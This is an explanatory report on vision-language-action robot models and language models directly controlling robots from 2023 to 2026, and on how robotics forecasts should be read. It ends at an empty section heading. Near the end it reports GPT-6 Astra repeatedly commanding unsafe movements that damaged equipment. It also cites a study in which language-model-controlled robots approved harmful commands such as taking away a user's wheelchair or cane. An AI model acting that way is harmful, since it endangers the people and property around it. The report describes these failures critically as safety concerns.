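# How robotics forecasts moved after vision-language-action robot models, 2023 to 2026

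## Robot foundation models and how robotics forecasts are read

A robot foundation model is a neural network trained on large and varied data to control robots across many tasks. Previously, each task needed a separate program or model. Since 2023 the most prominent kind has been the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model, a network already trained on web pictures and text to describe images and answer questions about them.

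Predictions of when robots will do ordinary physical work, such as housework, come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites and individual roboticists. Any of these predictions could have changed once robots began to follow instructions in unfamiliar homes. To judge whether they changed by the right amount, a reader needs to know something about how the robots work and exactly what each forecast predicts.

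### Robots before 2023

Most industrial robots run fixed programs. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer specifies the motion, and the part arrives in the same position every time. Such programs break down where the surroundings change from day to day (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), as in a kitchen, which changes several times a day.

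Research laboratories used a more flexible method. They trained a controller, which roboticists call a policy, from data. But according to *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of 21 institutions, roboticists conventionally trained a separate policy for each application, each robot and even each environment. They hoped to replace these separate policies with a generalist robot policy, meaning one controller for many tasks and often for several kinds of robot.

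Language models first came into robotics as planners. The model broke a request into steps and picked a ready-made skill for each one, such as grasping or placing, which a separate controller then carried out. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) criticized this approach because the low-level controllers gained nothing from what the language model had learned from the web. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) don't count these planners as VLAs in their review, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, because their definition requires a VLA to generate the control commands itself.

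Starting in 2023 is slightly arbitrary. Google's RT-1, from 2022, already followed instructions across about 700 tasks, and Kawaharazuka and colleagues count it as the first VLA to unify a broad range of real robot tasks. But RT-1 was a small network designed for robotics, not built on a large vision-language model. RT-2 added that foundation in 2023, and Brohan and colleagues introduced the term "vision-language-action model" to describe it.

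### How a VLA works

RT-2 represented robot movements as text. Each command to the arm included a change in position along three axes, a change in rotation about three axes, the opening of the gripper, and a signal for "finished". Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each of the seven continuous quantities into 256 bins, so that a movement became a short string of whole numbers. Because vision-language models already produce text, they could train one to output these numbers when asked what the robot should do next. Software turned the numbers back into motion, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, forming what engineers call a closed control loop. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights), completed the loop only one to three times a second and had to run on remote servers.

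That is slow for delicate work. *ActionCache* (2026) divides current VLAs into models that output movements one token at a time, as RT-2 did, and models that generate a whole run of continuous movements together. An influential model of the latter type is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, give enough detail to follow one pass through the loop:

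1. Two or three cameras supply images. The instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints go in with them.
2. A pretrained vision-language model of 3 billion parameters converts the images and words into internal numerical representations.
3. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk of 50 successive movement commands.
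4. The robot executes part of the chunk, and then the model runs again on fresh images. Most of the robots in the study took 50 commands a second and re-ran the model after 25 of them, or every half second. Slower arms re-ran it every 0.8 seconds.

The refinement in step 3 goes by the name of flow matching. Write $A^{\tau}$ for the chunk at stage $\tau$, where $\tau = 0$ is pure noise and $\tau = 1$ is the finished chunk, and $o$ for the images, instruction and joint angles. Each of the ten steps computes

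$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o),$$

where $v$ is a direction that the network supplies. During training, researchers blend a recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise towards the recording. The roundabout procedure has a purpose. There is often more than one good way to reach past a cup, to its left or to its right, and a model that averaged the two would knock the cup over. Starting from different random numbers lets the model settle on one or the other.

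A full pass took 73 milliseconds to compute on a consumer graphics card. But the robot carries out each chunk of commands without using new images, so if something slips, the correction may have to wait for the next pass.

The recorded movements come mostly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Somebody performs the task this way hundreds of times, in the account that a robot-test designer gave for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the aim of this training, known as imitation learning, as

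$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $a_{t:t+H}$ for the movements the operator made from moment $t$ on, $o_t$ for the images and joint angles at that moment, and $\ell$ for the instruction. Training adjusts the weights to make the operator's movements as probable as possible under the model.

Training usually has two stages. For π0, Physical Intelligence pretrained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, including its own data from 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. It then fine-tuned on one task at a time, using 5 hours of careful demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that short tasks needed far less data, as few as 100 demonstrations. Both stages matter because polished demonstrations contain too few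 mistakes to teach a model how to recover from them, while the messier pretraining data includes recoveries.

Demonstrations are expensive, and much of the work since 2024 has aimed to reduce the need for them. In the first training phase of π0.5, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other robots and web data. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6* that when a robot learns only by imitation, small errors compound and it can at best match its demonstrators. Their model therefore also trains on its own attempts, scored by outcome, and on moments when a person steps in to correct the robot. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. The model can then learn from poor recordings, and the operator can still ask for fast, faultless work at run time.

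Two similar videos can show readers of a forecast very different things. One robot may fold a shirt using a general model and an instruction alone, while another may use a model fine-tuned on 100 hours of practice with shirts on that same table. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations use fine-tuned models. They advise against assuming transfer, meaning success with objects, rooms or instructions absent from the training data, unless someone has explicitly shown it.

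### The releases

These were the main releases forecasters could react to. Using general-purpose language models to control a robot or supervise a VLA, as Anthropic has tested, is a separate line of work.

- July 2023: RT-2, in which Brohan and colleagues turned a vision-language model into a robot controller.
- October 2023: Open X-Embodiment, for which O'Neill and colleagues pooled over a million recorded robot trajectories from 22 kinds of robot.
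- October 2024: π0, which generated continuous movements fast enough for folding laundry.
- March 2025: Gemini Robotics, a VLA based on the Gemini 2.0 model, which Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, announced for Google DeepMind.
- April 2025: π0.5, which cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data.
- September 2025: Gemini Robotics 1.5, which works through a task in explicit reasoning before it moves, as Google DeepMind (2025) described it.
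- November 2025: π0.6, together with π\*0.6, the version that learns from its own attempts.
- April 2026: π0.7, which recombined learned skills to use kitchen appliances in new ways.

### Three kinds of forecast

In a survey, many AI researchers answer the same written question at the same time. The main result is usually a median date, the year by which their combined answers give the event a 50% chance. If the organisers repeat the wording a few years later, the two medians can be compared directly. However, the respondents are AI researchers in general, so few of them may have worked with a robot.

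Forecasting platforms update their numbers from day to day, so a jump after a particular release is visible. On Manifold, traders bet play money on an outcome, and the market price serves as a probability. On Metaculus, participants enter probabilities or spreads of dates, and the site displays a combined figure called the community prediction. A forecast's meaning depends entirely on the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled. For example, "A robot makes coffee" might require one success on video or a success in any stranger's kitchen.

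Individual statements in essays and interviews contain the most reasoning and the fewest numbers. The test designer who spoke to Scientific American said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers alone. He clearly changed his mind, but without a probability or a date from before and after, readers can't tell by how much.

Dates and probabilities cannot be converted into one another. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each forecast when a robot that can empty any household's dishwasher will go on sale.

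| Chance that it has happened | by end of 2030 | by end of 2035 | by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 50% | 95% |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 65% |

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both have a median date of 2035 for a robotics milestone. Ana expects steady progress and gives a 2% chance that it happens by the end of 2030. Ben gives 30%, because he thinks the present method will either work soon or stall for a long time. After an impressive demonstration, Ben raises his 2030 figure to 40% but leaves his later ones unchanged, so a survey that records only medians shows no change. Ana moves her median from 2035 to 2033 but raises her 2030 figure only to 4%, so a market with a 2030 deadline barely moves. The probability of meeting a fixed deadline also falls each month if nothing happens, because less time remains.

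### Four milestones

Much disagreement about robot timelines comes from people using the same phrase for different events. For example, "robots that do housework" can mean any of four things.

A first demonstration is one success, perhaps the best of many attempts, so it is weak evidence of how the next attempt will go. For example, Rivière and Denain describe a humanoid that watered house plants from start to finish, pouring some of the water onto the leaves and the floor.

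Showing that a robot succeeds repeatedly in the laboratory requires a success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated standard. The company Figure released an hour of uncut video of a humanoid sorting packages with a claimed 95% accuracy, at about a quarter of a human worker's speed. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no real-world deployment of it.

A robot can go on sale before it can work autonomously. Stanford HAI notes that the Norwegian firm 1X opened a waitlist for a household robot priced at about $20,000. Rivière and Denain judged that the same robot's plant-watering demonstration did not appear autonomous. A forecast that resolves on sales could therefore come true even if a person is controlling the robots.

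Reliable unsupervised use means sustained ordinary work in which failures and interventions are rare. Some warehouse robots have reached it, such as Amazon's Vulcan, which picks and stows thousands of kinds of item and calls a person in the rare cases it cannot handle. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put reliability in such deployments above 99%. None of the six household tasks in Rivière and Denain's assessment had got past "validated in lab", the third of its five grades. The remaining gap is larger than it looks in percentages, because a household robot that does twenty jobs a day fails about once a day at 95% reliability and about once in fifty days at 99.9%.

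Reports can also put a figure in the wrong category. In a 2025 competition in simulated homes, the best team completed 12.4% of the tasks in full, but Stanford HAI prominently reports this as robots succeeding in only 12% of "real household tasks". The figure doesn't measure physical robots at any of the four milestones.

The same evidence also carries different weight for different milestones. Statisticians express this weight as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Footage of a robot tidying a stranger's bedroom nearly settles whether a first demonstration has happened. It is much weaker evidence that families will leave such robots alone in the house by 2030, because the same footage would exist even if the last few percentage points of reliability took another fifteen years. A forecaster who fully expected the footage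 has no reason to change their forecast. The test for each survey, market and roboticist is therefore whether the forecast moved as far as the evidence on its own milestone warranted.

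## What the vision-language-action models demonstrated, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the best VLA could move a drink can to a picture of a named celebrity, but it could not fold a towel. By April 2026 a VLA could fold T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms, even though it had no laundry data for those arms. Almost all the figures behind that change come from the organisations that built the models. Some are success rates, and others are progress scores, which give partial credit. A robot that always puts away half the dishes scores 50% on progress and 0% on success.

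### 2023: new words, old movements

RT-2 tested whether a robot could use what a model had learned from the web. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen, then ran about 6,000 trials, mostly with a wheeled, one-armed robot. They mainly compared RT-2 with RT-1, which was trained on the same demonstrations but wasn't built on a large vision-language model.

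On more than 200 familiar tasks, such as opening drawers and knocking over cans, the web knowledge made no difference. The two main versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, and RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time. On more than 280 tasks with new objects, backgrounds or rooms, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%, while RT-1 averaged 32%. Within this second group, the larger version of RT-2 succeeded 96% of the time against the easier new backgrounds but only 35% of the time at an office desk with monitors on it.

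RT-2 could also follow instructions involving concepts that appeared in none of the robot demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues asked it to move a can to Taylor Swift's picture, or an apple to the cup of the same colour. The larger version succeeded on 60% of such requests, against 17% for RT-1. To test whether web pretraining helped the model handle new settings, they trained a smaller version without it. Its success rate in those settings averaged 9%, against 44% for a model of the same size with web pretraining.

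But RT-2 learned no new movements from its web training data. It did badly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding towels. So the result was good evidence that robots would soon understand most household requests, but very little that they could carry them out.

Three months later, Open X-Embodiment tested a different kind of transfer, from one robot to another. O'Neill and colleagues retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on pooled data from nine kinds of robot arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. In one test, Google's robot attempted skills that were missing from its own data but present in data from another robot, the WidowX. Training on the pooled data raised the success rate from 27.3% to 75.8%. When the researchers removed the WidowX recordings, the rate fell to 42.8%, which suggests that most of the gain came from that robot's data.

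Pooling data from different robots did not always improve performance. In tests with new objects and rooms, the retrained RT-2 scored 61% and the original 62%. The small RT-1 model's score on Google's robot fell from 92% to 73%, apparently because the model lacked the capacity to absorb such varied data. It did much better on five smaller datasets, and on four of them it beat the method of the laboratory that had collected the data. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether the models could control a robot that was not in the training data.

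These results are now mostly of historical interest. RT-2 could not fold towels, but fifteen months later towel folding was one of the easier fine-tuning tests for π0.

### π0 and Gemini Robotics: longer and more delicate work

π0 made the jump from moving objects around to jobs that take 5 to 20 minutes. Black and colleagues first tested the model straight after pretraining on five tasks that its data included. It was close to perfect at folding a T-shirt that started flat on the table and at an easier version of clearing a table. They then fine-tuned it for harder jobs, such as unloading a dryer, packing eggs into a carton and building a cardboard box. On every one of these it earned more than half of the maximum score.

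Those are progress scores averaged over ten trials per task. Black and colleagues give most of the exact values only in charts. They report that some tasks did not work reliably and that nobody could predict how much data near-perfect performance would need.

Among the older methods compared with π0, the strongest were trained from scratch on the single task being tested. General pretraining had not yet helped with this kind of work. It often improved π0's score, sometimes doubling it, and the largest gains came on tasks that resembled the pretraining data. A version of π0 trained for no more steps than the other methods still beat them, so longer training alone does not explain the result.

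In March 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics reached a similar level with a similar method. After fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations per task, it averaged 79% success on long tasks that included folding an origami fox, and it packed a lunch box in every trial. With at most 100 demonstrations per task, it exceeded 70% success on seven of eight shorter tasks. Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, could also transfer skills between quite different robots. Skills that the developers had taught only to a two-armed tabletop robot also worked on a humanoid, and vice versa. Google DeepMind reported those transfer results mainly as progress scores.

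The weak point of this generation was that each impressive job needed its own fine-tuning, a requirement that π0.7 largely removed in 2026.

### π0.5: homes it had never seen

Until Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025, developers had tested VLAs mostly in laboratories and offices that resembled those in the training data. For π0.5, the company collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, then sent robots into homes that were not in the data. The robots put dishes in the sink, dropped laundry in a basket and tidied things into drawers. Physical Intelligence called this "open-world generalization".

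The most useful experiment varied the number of training homes from 3 to 104. The developers trained a separate copy of the model for each number and tested every copy in the same unfamiliar homes. Scores generally rose with the number of training homes. The copy trained on 104 homes did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves.

Training data from about a hundred homes therefore seems to have been enough to remove most of the drop in performance in new places, at least for these chores. This is more encouraging for household robots than a high score in one new kitchen, because it suggests that developers don't need data from every customer's house. The remaining failures had other causes. Robots struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, lost sight of a spill behind their own arm, or opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. The tests scored progress,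 so they don't show how often a robot finished a room without help.

π0.5 aged quickly too. When Ai and colleagues used it as a comparison in 2026, it did very poorly at tasks whose data came only from a larger robot, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well.

### π\*0.6: practice

π\*0.6 used practice to make robots more reliable at jobs they already knew. The method, called Recap, works in a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, while a person scores the attempts and sometimes steps in.
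2. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate, from the camera images, how many more steps the robot needs to succeed.
3. The software compares estimates before and after each stretch of movement. Suppose the network expects 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 300. The robot has gained 100 steps of progress for 50 steps of work, so the stretch counts as good.
4. The developers train the VLA on everything, good and bad, with a label on each stretch. At run time they ask for "good" movements only.

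On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. (The laundry results belong with the question of reliability, which a later section takes up.)

Halving failures is a large improvement, but a robot that succeeds 90% of the time needs to halve its failures nearly seven times to reach 99.9%. A forecaster cannot tell from the paper whether each further round of practice would halve them again.

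Some evidence comes from paying customers. Physical Intelligence published a statement in which a company that uses its models to pack orders reported clear gains in speed and reliability with each generation from π0 to π0.6. The company also mentioned less fatigue for its "remote intervention team", so people were still intervening.

### Toyota's controlled comparison

Many results came from developers' own tests of about ten trials, so some of the apparent progress may have been noise. To address this, Toyota Research Institute's *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2025) compared a model pretrained on many tasks with specialists trained on one task each, in about 1,800 real runs and 47,000 simulated ones.

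The reason for such numbers is simple arithmetic. If two robots have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each makes $n$ attempts, the typical random error in the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

If one robot succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in 70%, 10 attempts each give a random error of about 19 percentage points in the measured difference. That is nearly twice the real difference, so the worse robot will often score higher. With 50 attempts each, Toyota's usual number per task on real robots, the error is still about 9 points. With 200, the usual number in simulation, it falls to about 4, and the difference starts to become detectable.

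Toyota also ran the real-world tests blind and in random order to reduce bias, which more trials would not have fixed. The person who sets up a robot test decides where the mug goes and whether a sloppy fold counts as a success. If that person knows which model is about to run and hopes it wins, they may favour it without meaning to. Random order helps keep gradual changes, such as gripper wear or shifting afternoon light, from affecting one model more than the other.

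After fine-tuning, the pretrained general model was more successful overall than the specialist models and more robust when conditions changed. It could also learn new tasks with about a third to a fifth as much data. Without fine-tuning, the results were mixed.

This study is the best available evidence that general pretraining helps with physical tasks, but it isn't direct evidence for VLAs, because Toyota's model did not start from a large vision-language model. Ai and colleagues list it among generalist policies trained from scratch. The study supports the claim that training on varied robot data makes the next task easier to teach. It provides much less evidence about the value of web knowledge, which RT-2's comparisons test more clearly.

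### The Robot Olympics

Developers usually choose their own test tasks and can pick ones that suit their robots. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of chores he thought would be hard for robots, graded bronze, silver and gold across five events. He believed at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American. He later admitted that he had underestimated simple grippers.

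Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots had completed the "gold" task in three events and the "silver" task in the other two. The gold tasks were going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The silver tasks were turning a sock inside out and picking up imitation dog mess with a bag. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 separately for each task, using under nine hours of data for most of them.

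The company judged the other two gold tasks physically impossible for its robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

On average the robots succeeded 52% of the time and made 72% progress. Physical Intelligence did not publish the number of trials, and described the results as often inconsistent. It had not tried to maximise reliability, for instance by using the practice method from π\*0.6. For comparison, it fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same data without robot pretraining. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

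Because an outsider set the tasks, the results are harder to dismiss as a selection of flattering demonstrations. They still don't show a robot doing a chore it hadn't been taught, since it was trained on recordings of each task. But they do show how easy a first success had become by the end of 2025, when somebody with this model and about a day's worth of recordings could get a robot to do many fiddly household jobs about half the time. That was a good reason to bring forward forecasts of such first demonstrations, but a weaker reason to bring forward forecasts of dependable home robots.

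### π0.7: tasks it had not been trained on

π0.7 was the first of Physical Intelligence's models to do well at untaught tasks as well as in unfamiliar places. One addition to the model matters here. A separate image generator, itself pretrained on web data, can draw what the robot's cameras ought to see when the current step is finished. π0.7 then moves to make the picture come true. The generator produces a new picture whenever the instruction changes, or after four seconds.

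Ai and colleagues tested transfer in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, giving the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a clearly higher share than π0.5 and π0.6 did, though the exact rates appear only in a chart. They also tested instructions that reversed the training data, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier models tended to ignore these instructions and repeat the actions from their training data. π0.7 mostly followed them, although it could move food from the microwave back to the fridge only with the generated pictures.

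In a test of transfer between robots, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with two heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from smaller, lighter arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, using a vertical grasp that suited the big arms better than the tilted grasp in its training data. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

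That comparison is fairer than most, because the humans had the same starting position, time limit and scoring as the robot, with no practice. But it is small. The operators made 30 attempts in total, and 80.6% does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 30. The paper does not report how many attempts the robot made. "As good as experts" here means experts on their first few tries with an awkward machine, whereas a person folding by hand would rarely fail.

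The best-known test was loading an air fryer, a task for which nobody had collected demonstrations. When the developers told the robot only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it made some false starts and completed just part of the job, as Ai and colleagues acknowledged in their announcement. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the fryer and then picking up the potato. The developers then used those spoken instructions to train a higher-level model to give the steps itself. On five new tasks, the robot working alone roughly matched its performance with a human coach, and nobody had to record any further movements.

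One of the researchers, Shi, described an even larger effect. In an early air fryer experiment, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of rewording the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. This is one experiment recalled in an interview, so it deserves less weight than the paper's results. If the figures are roughly right, the model already had most of the necessary skill, which a short test with the wrong wording would have missed. But a robot whose success depends that much on phrasing would frustrate an ordinary household.

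The task may not have been entirely new to the model. After a long search of the training data, the developers found two recordings of a robot pushing in or moving an air fryer basket, as well as some open-source data from another robot. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data it is hard to say what counts as unseen, but they argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces. That seems right for forecasting, since most chores combine opening, lifting, placing and wiping. It also means that forecasters can't assume the same success on chores that need a movement absent from the data.

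Ai and colleagues retrained the model without the most varied fifth of its robot data, and its performance on new short tasks dropped sharply. Removing a random fifth did far less harm. This suggests that more varied data would further improve this kind of transfer, although the evidence comes from one company and a handful of short tasks.

π0.7 also matched the π\*0.6 specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, without any fine-tuning for those tasks. That doesn't mean it managed without practice. Its training data included the specialists' own attempts, so it inherited skills that earlier models had acquired the slow way. This is still a real advance on 2024, because one model now does what had taken several.

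π0.7 was less consistent on anything new. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at often over 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It generally needed coaching before longer new tasks, which lasted up to five minutes.

Those percentages are close to RT-2's from 2023, which were 91% to 93% on familiar tasks and 62% in new settings. But the tests became far harder in those three years, going from picking up an unfamiliar can to folding a shirt with unfamiliar robot arms. Developers tend to test their models on tasks where they succeed often but not always, so headline success rates stay about the same while the tasks change, and they understate how much robots have improved. The releases are strong evidence that the range of tasks grew, but much weaker evidence of reliability in deployment, because hardly any of them involved sustained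 ordinary use.

The table lists the main result for each release and for the two other tests. "No single figure" means the results are spread across separate tasks or charts.

| Release | Kind of transfer shown | Success rate | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (July 2023) | New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 62% | About 6,000 across all tests |
| Open X-Embodiment (October 2023) | Skills recorded only on another robot | 75.8% | 3,600 across all tests |
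| π0 (October 2024) | Long tasks after fine-tuning, some absent from pretraining | Over 50% of maximum score on each; not a success rate | 10 per task |
| Gemini Robotics (March 2025) | Long tasks after fine-tuning | 79% | No single figure |
| π0.5 (April 2025) | Chores in new homes | No single figure; progress scores | No single figure |
| Toyota study (July 2025) | New tasks after fine-tuning | No single figure; 3 to 5 times less data needed | About 1,800 real, 47,000 simulated |
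| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (September 2025) | Skills taught only to another robot | No single figure; progress scores | No single figure |
| π\*0.6 (November 2025) | Mainly practice on known tasks | No single figure; failures roughly halved on some hard tasks | No single figure |
| Robot Olympics (December 2025) | New tasks after fine-tuning | 52% | Not published |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | New tasks and new pairings of task and robot | 60% to 80% | Not published |

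## Language models controlling robots directly

VLAs learn to control robots from recordings of robots moving. In 2026 a second approach became practical, in which a general-purpose language model, of the kind behind chatbots, uses images from the robot's cameras to choose what the robot does, without a trained VLA. Depending on the system, the model picks from a library of ready-made motor skills, writes control code, or specifies the exact point where the gripper should go next.

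Language models had done badly in earlier attempts to control robots. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test in which a robot had to identify the package containing butter and bring it to somebody, the best language models scored about 40% and people scored 95%, Digitimes reported. Language models did better at programming robots than at steering them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed a set of robot-dog tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had, though it struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

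OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within weeks several research groups had connected it to robots.

### HomeBody

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, put Astra in charge of a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The team, from Stanford and Caltech, wanted to know whether a capable enough language model makes the VLA unnecessary. Their system works in four steps:

1. The robot explores the room. Astra chooses where it should walk, while cameras and a laser scanner record what is there.
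2. Astra builds a simulated copy of the room from these recordings. The copy and some stored pictures serve as spatial memory, so the system can plan around things the robot can't currently see.
3. A person gives an instruction, and Astra picks a skill and a target. The skills include walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down and opening a drawer.
4. The skill runs and returns its result with fresh images. Astra then moves on, tries again or changes the plan.

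In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags onto the island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. It also fetched a person's medicine from a drawer that was out of view when the request came. Huh and colleagues collected no training data for that kitchen and trained no new policy. They show the two jobs in videos but report no success rate or number of attempts, so these count only as first demonstrations. The clip of the robot picking something out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed.

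HomeBody is a much better version of the language-model planners that came before RT-2, but it shares their main weakness, which is that the robot can only use skills somebody has given it. A smarter model would be better at judging which cartons have gone bad, but the robot still couldn't wipe the counter until somebody added a wiping skill.

### Astra against trained policies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, also removed the skill library. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the measured position of both arms, and replied with a target position, angle and gripper opening for one or both arms. Conventional geometry software, with no learned components, checked that the arm could reach the target and calculated the joint movements. Astra then received new images and the gripper's remaining distance from the target. Each attempt could last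 up to 100 turns.

The test was RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks with a public leaderboard of 40 trained policies, including π0.5. Over 2,100 attempts Astra averaged 22.48% success. The best trained policy, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%, and π0.5 averaged 6.91%. The averages conceal very different profiles:

| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
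| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra solved an equation by placing the right symbol in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy succeeded at this task. On a mahjong task, Astra could pick the correct tile but completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best trained policy completed 90%.

The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not have. That can't explain the gap between language models, though, because GPT-5.5 had the same description and software and succeeded 0.88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also cite success rates of 0 to 5.5% on another set of simulated tasks, from *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published that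 July. Language models could barely control robots directly in mid-2026, but by September Astra was competitive with trained policies.

Whether Astra "beats VLAs" depends on the benchmark. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports results on five. On tabletop tasks with altered lighting, layouts and wording, Astra roughly tied with π0.5, at 83.5% against 83.9%. On two-armed tasks it scored 76%, ahead of the next-best system at 66.8%. But when the simulated robot had fingered hands instead of grippers, Astra scored 19%, π0.5 37% and the best trained policy 60.5%. Zhou and colleagues call these results "zero-shot", but they support only the weaker claim that Astra needed no retraining, because it had example movements and written steps to consult in each task.

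*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) reports a much higher success rate of 81.9% on RoboDojo. Astra first studied each benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote notes, reference movements and helper programs for its own use. It also had ten times the usual number of steps. Most of the improvement came from the extra steps, which let Astra detect a failed grasp and try again. Attempts took more than three hours on average, and the simulation paused while Astra computed its next action, so a real robot could not use this method directly.

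### A simulated humanoid with household tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test closer to housework. The company, which compares AI models, gave each model control of a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. The models used the same kind of software that lets them act as programming agents. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs in different scenes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

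GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal.

The chores went much worse. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished an attempt with even one item of laundry in the washing machine, although the task was only to move the laundry there from a chair. The laundry result is more relevant to forecasts about home robots than the 61 successes, and it would lead to quite different conclusions. But the cart task is evidence against a simple rule that language models fail whenever parts must fit together.

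In October, Artificial Analysis had previewed a companion test in which language models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. The humanoid version tests more of the body, since the robot has to walk, look around and use two hands, but it runs in simulation and so avoids the wear and danger of real machinery.

### On physical robots

Tests on real robots showed the same split between easy and hard tasks. The Joint Research Team ran Astra on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations, though people wrote instructions for each machine and sometimes suggested where to grip. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one of the arms and completed 9 of 23 search tasks on a wheeled robot. It failed to plug something into a socket in all 11 trials, across three robots.

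When one arm blocked its own camera's view of a vase, Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then put a flower in. People who teleoperate robots rarely move an arm to get a better camera view because they can look at the scene themselves, so their recordings contain few examples for a VLA to imitate.

Retrying helped a lot in simulation but was less useful on physical robots. A dropped object could stay out of reach, and a hard collision could trigger a safety stop that ended the trial. In one test, a robot hand overheated after repeated attempts to grasp. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for Astra's output, and a single manipulation trial took more than an hour.

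Zhou and colleagues measured a 40% success rate on their own real-robot tasks. Basic picking and placing was reliable, but some constrained tasks failed every time. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their hardware evaluation after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Unsafe movements are a more serious problem than slowness for unsupervised use at home.

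A robot can also be unsafe by doing exactly what it is asked. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, described a study that gave language models controlling robots instructions involving physical harm, abuse or unlawful behaviour. Every model failed the tests, and the models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The models tested predate Astra, so the failure rate may have changed. But a household robot that relies on a language model's judgement still needs to be tested on harmful instructions as well as on how well it handles objects.

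### Robot data as the main bottleneck

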